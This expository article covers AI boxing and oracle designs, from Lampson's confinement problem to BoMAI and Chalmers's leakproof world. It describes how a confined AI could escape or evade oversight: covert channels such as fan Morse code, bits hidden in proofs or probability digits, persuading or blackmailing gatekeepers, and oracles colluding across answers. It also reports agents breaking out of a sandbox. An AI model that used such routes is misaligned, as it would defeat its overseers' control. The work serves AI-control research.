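# Can a boxed AI be kept from learning about us through the questions we ask it?

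## What boxing an AI means, and the objection from the query

AI boxing, also called containment or confinement, means running a powerful AI system in isolation and letting it communicate with the outside world only through a few supervised channels. The simplest box is a computer with a screen, a keyboard and no network connection, and a person who types in questions and reads the replies. That person is called the gatekeeper and could also give the AI more access. An oracle AI is a boxed AI that is permitted only to answer questions. It cannot send email, run code on other machines or order parts. A query is anything that people pass into the box for the AI to work on, whether a one-line question or a folder of data.

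People want to box AI systems whose goals they do not trust. Developers train a modern AI instead of programming it, and they have no reliable way to tell what it will try to do when nobody is checking. Isolation lets them test the system before they decide how far to trust it. It might also let them use the system without ever trusting it, since a mathematician can check an AI's proof line by line whatever the AI's motives.

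In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for this kind of containment. *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the signatories want AI systems "airgapped", meaning cut off from the internet, until someone has shown that they are safe. The letter followed months of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. In the best-known incident, a swarm of 1,000 OpenAI agents left their sandbox (a sealed software environment), took over online message boards to communicate with each other, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models.

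Developers also have a more everyday reason to box an AI. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, splits the risk from an AI agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have reduced the chance of failure, but the potential damage keeps growing as people give agents more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and now it routinely grants that access. A box caps the potential damage, whatever goals the system turns out to have.

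LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate on AI risk, lists two difficulties in its entry on AI boxing. The AI might find a way to act on the world directly, or it might persuade someone to let it out. According to the entry, the risk of persuasion makes it doubtful that a box could hold a superintelligent system for long. The evidence it cites is the AI Box Experiment, a game in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, by text chat until the gatekeeper gives in or time runs out. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI five times and Justin Corwin 26 times, and both won many but not all of their games. Yudkowsky never published his transcripts, his opponents had approached him, and a gatekeeper has very little at stake in a game. The games therefore show that a person can persuade a gatekeeper, but they provide little evidence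 of how often a machine would. The winners were also human and knew roughly what sort of person they were talking to. A boxed AI would have to learn what its gatekeeper was like, and its designers may hope that it can't.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on untrusted programs long before AI made the problem urgent. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a program, the customer, that runs another program, the service, on its own data. For example, a firm might feed its accounts into a tax program that another company wrote and keeps secret. Ordinary access controls can stop the tax program from reading files it wasn't given, but it has to read the accounts to do its job, and it may then pass them to its owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer can complain about the wrong outputs, but a leak, Lampson points out, generally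 leaves no sign. The confinement problem is to let an arbitrary program serve its caller while making it unable to leak the caller's data.

Some of the leaks on his list are obvious. The service can store the data and return it the next time its owner calls. It can write the data to a file in the owner's directory or to a temporary file the owner can read, or send it as a message to another of the owner's programs. It can also hide data in the bill. The owner has to see the bill, but a strict format limits the hidden data to a few bits or tens of bits.

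Two further examples, from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, need no message in the ordinary sense. Some systems don't let one program read a file while another has it open for writing. A service can open a file for writing to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0, and a spying program can read the bit by trying to open the same file and checking for an error. With two more files acting as clocks, one to announce that a bit is ready and one to confirm receipt, the two programs can pass a stream of data without writing any of it to a file.

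The other example uses only the load on the machine. The service computes heavily for a while, then reads heavily from disk, and a program running at the same time can detect the resulting changes in the system's performance. Other activity on the machine adds noise, but codes from information theory can still get the message through as long as the service has any effect on performance, though a smaller effect makes the channel slower.

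Lampson sorts these paths into storage channels (anything the service can write and an outside program can read, then or later), legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the system, which nobody meant to carry information. Later usage also counts unintended storage paths as covert. Lampson does not expect anyone to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list covers only the range he could think of.

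His first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but hardly any useful program could work under that restriction, since even a request to the operating system counts as a call. So he allows calls to other programs that are either trusted or confined themselves. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposes masking, in which the caller, rather than the program, determines what goes into them. The customer works out the bill in advance from a published specification. The operating system holds the program to an agreed pattern of activity, if necessary by slowing it down or adding unneeded disk accesses. This can be very inefficient, and a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer just to limit how much the covert channels can carry.

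### What gets in

In a box, the AI takes the place of Lampson's service, and the people asking it questions take the place of the customer. Every leak on Lampson's list still matters, because an AI that can signal through the load on a machine can reach someone other than its gatekeeper. But Lampson is not concerned with what the service itself learns, since the customer gives it the data on purpose and is harmed only if the data reaches the service's owner. With a boxed AI, there can be harm even without an owner, because people may want to keep information from the program itself. The flow of information into the box then matters as much as the flow out, as the philosopher David Chalmers has argued about AIs confined to simulated worlds.

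Keeping a boxed AI from learning about us would be useful. An AI that cannot tell a test from real use has a harder time behaving well only during tests, and one that knows nothing about its gatekeeper has less information to use if it tries to persuade them.

Lampson's rules work rather badly in this direction, though the memoryless rule does help. A language model already obeys that rule if it keeps no notes between conversations and its weights (the numbers fixed by training) never change. Such a model cannot build up a picture of its gatekeeper over a month of separate questions. But it starts every conversation with whatever training left in its weights, and for current models that includes traces of an enormous amount of human writing, possibly the gatekeeper's own. Lampson's rule doesn't cover this, because it applies only to what a program keeps from earlier calls.

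Masking has a different weakness, because people would have to control everything their messages reveal to the AI, and they don't choose most of their writing habits. Airgapping doesn't address the problem either, since an airgapped AI still has to receive the questions it answers.

### Measuring a leak in bits

How bad a leak is depends on how much passes through it, and information theory gives the unit. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. The entropy of an unknown quantity X is the average number of bits needed to settle it:

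H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value. Suppose eight people have access to the terminal of a boxed AI, and each is equally likely to have written a given query. The entropy is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Three yes-or-no questions, each halving the group that remains, are enough to find the writer.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, when somebody sees a second thing Y:

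I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Say four of the eight people write "colour" and four write "color". A query containing the word narrows the possible writers from eight to four, which leaves 2 bits of entropy, so the spelling carries 1 bit about the writer. If all eight spelled it the same way, the spelling would be independent of the writer and the mutual information would be zero.

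A rarer habit might belong to only one of the eight, Ada, who always types two spaces after a full stop. Seven times out of eight the query has single spaces, which rules out only Ada and leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, of uncertainty. One time in eight it has double spaces, which leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the habit reveals about 0.54 bits. That is roughly half as much as the spelling reveals, yet Ada's queries identify her completely. Because mutual information is an average, a low figure doesn't guarantee that every person is protected.

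Weak clues also add up. If each query carries a hundredth of a bit about its writer, and the clues are independent once the writer is fixed, a hundred queries from the same person can carry up to one bit. The total can't exceed the 3 bits there were to learn. For a stranger the limit is higher, at about 33 bits, which is enough to single out one person among eight billion. The tens of bits in Lampson's strictly formatted bill could be enough to identify anyone alive. A 500-character query, stored at 8 bits per character, takes up 4,000 bits. Most of those bits spell out the question, but less than 1% of them would be enough to identify the person asking.

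In one respect, the inward flow is less dangerous than Lampson's. His service sends information deliberately, so it can use a code that makes the most of a faint channel. A gatekeeper leaks information only by accident, and inefficiently, so how much the AI learns depends on its skill as a receiver.

### The objection from the query

*Truesight: Or, The Model Knows You Wrote This At 2 AM*, a LessWrong post, argues that the receiver is very skilled. Truesight is an informal name for a language model's ability to infer things about a text's author that the text does not state. The post credits the name to the writers Janus and Gwern, among others. In its example, a model reads a paragraph and concludes that the author is not a native English speaker, probably comes from Northern Europe, works in finance and was typing on a phone. The post attributes this ability to models learning by predicting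 text, since the wording of a text depends on who wrote it.

The post treats a gatekeeper's question to a boxed AI like any other piece of writing. The way a person asks it, including the word choice, syntax and typos, "is itself a text sample subject to the same inferential compression". So even a minimal query, carefully sanitised to remove identifying facts, may leak more than its senders intend.

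Let W be whatever the designers want to keep from the AI, such as who is asking, from where, and whether the exchange is a test. Let Q be the query after cleaning. In a perfect box, the mutual information I(W;Q) would be zero. This is close to what security researchers call noninterference, where changing the secrets changes nothing that the observer can see. The objection is that a useful question in a person's own words practically always leaks some information about W, and that a model good at predicting text will be good at recovering it. This is a little stronger than the claim in the post, which is only that sanitised queries "may" leak.

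If the standard is zero leakage, the objection wins almost too easily, because few things in a shared world are perfectly independent of each other. But a hundredth of a bit about somebody's spelling endangers nobody, so what matters is the size of the leak and what the model does with it. *Truesight* warns mainly about the use. Over many exchanges, the model picks up facts that people meant to keep from it, and those facts affect its answers in a way that is hard to check. A gatekeeper who can judge whether an answer is harmful still cannot tell from the answer alone that the model would have answered a different reader differently. Like the leaks Lampson complained about, this leaves no evidence behind.

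The post proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench. Its author says none of the work has been done yet, and describes the existing evidence for truesight as mostly anecdotes and striking demonstrations. Models would choose a writer's native language, region, education or profession from fixed options, and would match a snippet of text to one of several candidate authors. Researchers would then repeat both tasks after masking names, standardizing punctuation or paraphrasing the text, to see how much of the performance remains. The benchmark uses fixed options because a model trained to be polite may decline to guess aloud at somebody's background while still assigning the right answer a high probability.

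Much of this design is meant to rule out what the post calls "boring explanations", such as the text mentioning the writer's job or employer, or the model recognising an author from its training data. That makes sense for testing whether style alone is enough. But a gatekeeper has to account for them too, because a leak through a place name does as much harm as one through comma habits.

The post also excludes the open-ended question "who is this?", asked without a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) later tested this. Claude Fable 5.2, with no web access and no list of names, identified the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. So the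 objection relies on a real possibility, at least for people who have published a lot. But peer reviews are also full of technical opinions, so the 55% figure mixes recognition by wording with recognition by views.

### Content, style and circumstances

That mixture is a reason to separate a query's content, style and circumstances. The content is what somebody asks, and the style is how they ask it. The circumstances are when the query arrives, what came before it, and the fact that anybody is asking at all. Suppose a gatekeeper types, "Will the deck still carry 40 tonnes if we leave out the second girder?"

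The AI can learn from the query's content that there is a bridge, that it has to bear heavy lorries, and that somebody would like to build it more cheaply. It can learn from the style that the writer uses metric units, refers to the designers as "we", and knows the vocabulary. The circumstances may also be informative. If the same question about the third girder came an hour earlier, that suggests the savings so far were not enough. The fact that the question was asked at all suggests that the people outside either lack the software to work out the answer or do not trust the answer they got.

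Mutual information splits along the same lines. Writing C for content, S for style and T for circumstances, the total leak about the secret W is

I(W; C,S,T) = I(W;C) + I(W;S|C) + I(W;T|C,S)

where each term counts only what its part adds to the parts before it. A gatekeeper who removes every trace of personal style brings the middle term to zero and leaves the other two as they were. *Truesight* aims mainly at the middle term, with its word choice, syntax and typos, though its phrase about the accumulated structure of interaction belongs to the last. Its subtitle shows how the parts run into each other: the hour of writing is a circumstance, and the model is supposed to infer it from the style.

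Each part needs a different kind of cleaning. Names and places can be removed from the content, but some content has to stay because the AI needs it to do the work. Even careful editing leaves clues. Somebody who wants to hide the metric habit might convert 40 tonnes into 88,185 pounds, but the AI could notice that this odd number converts back to a round number of tonnes. Style seems less necessary, since the answer about the girder does not depend on how the question is phrased. A fixed form with boxes for load, span and material would carry very little style, but it would only allow questions that fit the form.

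Rewording a question cannot remove the circumstances in which it was asked, because they are not part of the text. The designers can hide some of them by following Lampson, since a model with no clock and no memory between calls cannot directly tell the time or the order of the questions. It is harder to hide the fact that the question came up at all. The designers could mix in questions whose answers they do not need, much as Lampson's operating system adds pointless disk accesses, but this would use the AI's time and require effort to invent decoys that look real.

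## Limiting what a boxed AI can say

A boxed AI can act on what it has inferred about people only through its outputs, so most early proposals for oracle AI focus on its answers. Some make the answers too short to hold an argument or a hidden program. Others don't limit length but design the AI's rewards so that it gains nothing by manipulating the reader.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concedes that oracles are "not particularly safe". People can still fall into traps, give in to social engineering or come to depend on the machine. But the paper rates an oracle as strictly safer than an AI that can act freely, and adds that people can add many extra layers of precaution.

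Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, describe several of these layers. The most drastic one limits the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so it can't make threats, flatter anyone in conversation or supply a blueprint with a concealed flaw. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom admit that the content of even these answers can steer people. For example, a false "yes" could do damage if a health ministry asked whether a new vaccine was ready for general use and acted on the answer.

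They would also reset the oracle to the same starting state after each answer, much as Lampson's memoryless rule requires. A reset oracle cannot remember a plan it began in an earlier answer, but it may be able to reconstruct one, because people choose their next question based on the last answer. If the oracle said on Monday that a bridge would hold without its second girder, and someone asks on Tuesday about the third girder, the reset oracle can infer roughly what it said on Monday.

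Publishing the list of questions in advance prevents any answer from changing a later question. But it also rules out follow-up questions, which are how people usually catch an expert's mistakes.

### Counting the bits in an answer

An AI that chooses from n possible answers can convey at most log₂ n bits. For longer texts, the number of bits needed to store the text is a rough upper limit. The table assumes 8 bits per character, six characters per word and 40 characters per line of computer code.

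| Answer | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 bits |
| A probability from 0.000 to 0.999 | 10 bits |
| A document of 1,000 words | 48,000 bits |
| A proof of 76,000 lines | 24 million bits |
| A proof of 17 million lines | 5.4 billion bits |

An AI cannot use all of this capacity without raising suspicion, because most of the possible answers would look wrong. But it can use details that nobody checks. Hardly anyone would act differently on a probability of 0.731 than on one of 0.734, so the AI could choose the last digit freely and hide about 3.3 bits in it. Ten such answers could carry the 33 bits needed to identify a stranger. Rounding every probability to one digit would prevent this, and the reader would lose very little.

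In mathematics, a useful answer can be very long. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

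Suppose Claude were kept in a box that could send out only one bit, and were asked to prove a mathematical hypothesis. A checking program inside the box, which Claude could not alter, would read the proof and turn a light outside green if every step were valid. Mathematicians would then know that the hypothesis was true. Claude could withhold a proof it had found, but it could not turn the light green for a false statement unless it found a fault in the checker. A green light would therefore be much more trustworthy than an ordinary "yes" from an oracle.

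Mathematicians would still not know why the hypothesis is true. To find out, they would have to read the proof, and the AI could name the lemmas and order the steps in many ways without making the proof invalid. If it had only one free choice between two options every hundred lines, it could hide 170,000 bits in the long version and 760 in the short one. Lean would not flag these choices, since none of them is an error.

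The one-bit box would also have made the proof harder to find, because Levent Alpöge could hardly have guided an AI whose only output was a light. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

### Questions that are safe to ask

People can look for questions to which no answer would do much harm, instead of shortening the answers to every question. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) gives the example of researchers deciding which of two possible cancer cures to test first. If they start with the wrong one, they still find the cure, but three years later. He considers it safe to ask an AI which to try first because each option is equally likely to be right, a person could have made the same choice without help, and the answer takes only one bit. He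 argues that the AI's advice is like a very lucky guess, so it can speed up the cure without changing the outcome.

A hostile AI that knew the right option would name the wrong one. The researchers would then lose three years, instead of the year and a half they would lose on average by tossing a coin. So the harm is limited, but many people would die in an extra year and a half without a cure for cancer. The harm is also limited because people checked beforehand that they could accept either answer. Yampolskiy would have a group of experts review each question this way. They could do that for two treatments, but no panel could foresee the effects of every possible page of text.

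Yampolskiy also sorts communication with the AI into graded levels, so that researchers can start with very restricted exchanges and decide separately whether to allow freer ones. None of the levels deals with covert channels. *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Yampolskiy thinks secure long-term confinement is unlikely, and hopes only that his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

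### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and that release brings it the highest possible reward. If the oracle can give any answer it chooses, it will then give one that leads to its release.

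The low-bandwidth oracle avoids this by choosing from a short list of answers, from which its designers have removed any that might lead to an escape. If they want it to give more general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, and it presumably depends on who is reading.

Suppose the list holds five companies, and people want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. They read the answer, act on it if they like, and wait for the week to end. If r(o) is the final rank of the company the oracle chose, its reward is

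R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list. The oracle earns 1 for choosing the best performer, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

This rule has a flaw if many investors see the answer. They may rush to buy shares of whichever company the oracle names, and that alone may raise the price. The oracle's answer would then cause the outcome it was meant to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

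Splitting a long answer between several oracles can bring back the original danger. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, even though each half would be safe on its own, and both benefit when somebody reads the message and lets them out.

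The same problem arises if one oracle answers many questions and also values the rewards for later answers. So each question has to be a separate episode, in which the oracle maximises only the reward for its next answer.

The low-bandwidth design does nothing to keep the oracle ignorant of people, and some of its uses depend on the oracle knowing them well. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the designers need not tell a sufficiently intelligent oracle what the reward is, because it could deduce what they want. In their example, the oracle chooses a research project, and the designers fund it along with another picked at random. They then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out, and they can judge "better" entirely subjectively. This works, Armstrong and O'Rourke write, if the oracle is "sufficiently smart and knowledgeable about us and our future reactions".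 An oracle that could infer the designers' tastes from the wording of a query would be better at this task.

### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle can write at any length, but it earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. People ask it about some quantity F that they will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit, and it gives an answer o. Usually the system then ends the episode with no reward and shuts the oracle down, and only afterwards does anyone read the answer. Occasionally, with some small probability, an erasure happens instead. In that case nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the oracle against it. The reward is

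R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula that gives the highest average score to an answer equal to the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the oracle thinks a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 gives it an average score of −4, while answering 8 gives it −8. So it answers 6.

This oracle gains no reward by persuading a reader to open the box. If somebody reads its answer, the reward is already zero, and if the answer is erased, there is no reader to persuade.

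The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this in a small experiment with 26 fictional companies. With no published prediction, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the prediction was erased, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in cases where the prediction was published. For a company that would have earned 6, the network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8.

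An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would be more worrying, because it could profit from changing the outcome. For the same company, its best answer would be 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That answer would be perfectly accurate, but publishing it would have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle's answer is off by 1.8, but that oracle has no incentive to move the market.

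The design works only for questions that a machine can score later. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when an erasure hides the oracle's answer, or there will be no result to score the answer against. People must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automatic scoring system also has to resist manipulation, because it alone now determines the oracle's reward.

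All of this assumes that the oracle maximises the reward its designers wrote down, and only within the current episode. If training has given it other goals, the counterfactual oracle is an untrusted AI that can send people any amount of text. A short list of answers still gives some protection, because it restricts what the AI can say whatever its goals are.

### BoMAI, the AI with its operator sealed in

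BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) also depends on rewards, but the person who reads its output is inside the box with it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) place a computer and a human operator in a room from which no information can escape while the door is shut. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get zero reward.

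"Myopic" means that BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode alone. It could persuade the operator to do something in the outside world, but by the time he did, the episode would be over and its rewards fixed, so power over the outside world would be useless to it. The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal, and Cohen and colleagues do not count his presence as a safety measure.

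BoMAI learns how its surroundings work by using evidence to update the probabilities of many world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

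Sealing the room isn't enough on its own, because BoMAI could be wrong about where its reward comes from. It might model the reward as whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does. An operator tricked by BoMAI could then leave the room and start a process that later changes the number.

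Cohen and colleagues penalise world-models that use a lot of memory during an episode, so that BoMAI will prefer the correct hypothesis. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that tracks outside events as they happen.

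They call a world-model benign if the reward in it does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's own actions in that episode caused. Their safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P[there is an i₀ such that ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is benign for every i > i₀] = 1

where ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the world-model that BoMAI considers most probable at the start of episode i, and so the one it plans with. By making the penalty harsh enough, the designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on benign models for good as close to 1 as they like.

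The proof assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's world-models. BoMAI would then have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no computer could do. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the memory assumption from a public leaderboard of game-playing and control programs. Among the programs that scored above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is far from a test of the assumption.

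The theorem also gives no value for i₀, so BoMAI might be dangerous for a very long time before then. A harsher penalty may even lengthen this period, because it also lowers the true model's starting weight relative to simpler models. Cohen and colleagues make only informal claims about this period, both in the original paper and in a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there.

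That expectation is reasonable for a system that starts out knowing nothing. A language model would already have a picture of the world outside the room, though it might still have to learn about the door.

Even a benign BoMAI has a reason to influence the operator inside the room. It is rewarded for convincing him, so it may mislead him if he can't recognise a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, since people can find the mistakes later and return better informed. They take more seriously the possibility of blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing once he left. An operator who understood the design could therefore ignore the threat if he stayed calm, though he might give in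 if he was frightened.

### The AI-box experiments

Whether people can safely read free text from an AI depends on how easily text can persuade them. Yudkowsky began his AI-box games in 2002, playing the AI himself, to answer people who said that no AI could talk them into releasing it. The first two games had a minimum length of two hours. Nathan Russell let him out in March of that year and David McFadzean did in July, although Yudkowsky had promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if he failed.

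Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for later games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking until the time is up and may not consult friends. The AI player also decides the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary AI. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has produced one that works.

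Neither side may reveal the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky made this rule because he thought people who read a transcript would decide that the winning argument would never have worked on them. The secrecy also means that nobody can study the method or train gatekeepers to resist it.

Yampolskiy objects in *Leakproofing the singularity* that the experiments were "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". Several of the rules do favour the AI. A real project could appoint a committee of gatekeepers, let them walk away from the conversation, and test the AI's claims for itself. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but he set out to dispute the claim that a release could never happen, and one release is enough to refute it.

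The results also seem to depend on what the gatekeeper has to lose. After his two wins for small sums, Yudkowsky played three games for much larger stakes and won only one. The gatekeeper who released him in that game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money, and that he still favoured boxing where it makes sense. Tuxedage reports success as the AI player in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but also lost two games against the highest bidders. In one of them the gatekeeper had paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 for losing. That conversation ran to about 13,000 words over two and a half hours, far more than any low-bandwidth oracle gets.

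There were few games and the players chose to take part, so this is only weak evidence that stakes matter. It is mildly encouraging, because the gatekeeper of a dangerous AI would have more at stake than $750.

### How well AI persuades people now

Researchers can now measure how well actual AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had researched them for about eight hours each. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more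 than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then tested something close to output throttling. They made the AI write messages of about 55 words at a human pace, instead of its usual 294 words almost instantly. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups in the study, the number of such claims correlated closely with persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

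Limiting an AI's output makes it less persuasive, though by less than one might hope. The throttled AI wrote about 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900 but kept about 70% of its persuasive effect. It was still as persuasive as coached champions. Those 350 words take up about 17,000 bits, so the experiment does not show how persuasive a one-bit or ten-bit answer can be. The experiment also changed the length and speed of the messages together, so it is hard to know which a box should restrict first.

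Changing someone's opinion is a much smaller step than getting them to release a dangerous machine. The study's closest measure of action was how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That fading would matter for a policy that people vote on next year, but a gatekeeper only has to stay persuaded long enough to open the box.

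An AI might instead avoid open argument and nudge people over many ordinary conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people who had already used a custom chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

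The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote for a payment of $1,500 a month, that corresponds to a shift of about 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The main reason seems to be that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics news story to the site, but only 60% had seen a mention by the end. Even if the whole effect came from those 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to favour one side. That moved opinions by 0.17 standard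 deviations, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

This is fairly good news when a boxed AI is answering questions about bridges or proofs, because it would have few natural chances to argue for its release, and changing the subject would arouse suspicion. But gatekeepers are likely to ask it about safety and whether they can trust it, which would give it the opening that the chatbot in the experiment usually lacked. The experiment also measured average effects on thousands of people who had no power to release anything, while a boxed AI would need to persuade only one gatekeeper once.

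## Keeping a boxed AI ignorant of the world outside

An AI that knows nothing about people would find it hard to persuade them. In 2010, Chalmers made a well-known case for keeping a boxed AI ignorant of people and explained why this can never fully succeed.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

Chalmers suggests that people first create advanced AI inside a simulated world, where it could do as it liked but couldn't act directly on our world. People would watch how it behaved and then decide whether to give it a body or connect it to the internet. In the ideal version, which he calls leakproof, nothing could get out of the simulation.

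Chalmers argues that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useless to people unless it affects them, and at a minimum they have to observe it. Those observers can also open the box, so anything they see might lead them to open it. If the AI can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure. If it can't, it can still behave in whatever way would make them release it, provided it understands them well enough. Chalmers thinks human texts would teach it enough, at least if it were as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice.

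The designers therefore have to stop information from leaking in. Chalmers would not communicate with the AI directly or give it access to information about us. But the design of its world would still contain clues about the designers. For example, if the simulated world were exactly 2²⁰ units wide, its inhabitants might guess that it ran on binary hardware. Chalmers recommends removing such quirks, along with any hint that the world had a designer, but he expects a superintelligence to find some that people missed. Even without hints, it might try to escape in case designers exist.

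Saving computing power can give the AIs more clues about the outside world. Simulating a whole physical world, including the AIs' own brains, would take an enormous amount of computation, so Chalmers considers a world with simple physics in which the AIs' minds run as separate programs. This would also make it harder for them to inspect and improve their own minds. But when they examined their bodies, they would find no brains. Chalmers expects them to conclude that the mind is separate from the physical world, and they might also conclude that someone built that world.

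Still, an AI that knew only that it might have designers couldn't know whether they get cancer, so it couldn't know whether to offer them a cure. It would have to guess, and the people watching might notice when it guessed wrong. Chalmers includes "Minimize input" among his practical maxims. He thinks a box would almost certainly fail to hold a superintelligence that wanted to escape, but that partial isolation is still worthwhile for early systems. He expects it to give people at least an initial period to observe an AI without giving it control over our world.

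In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers praises Yampolskiy's analysis of confinement but is not sure that people should keep an AI boxed forever if they have reason to think it benign. He argues that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

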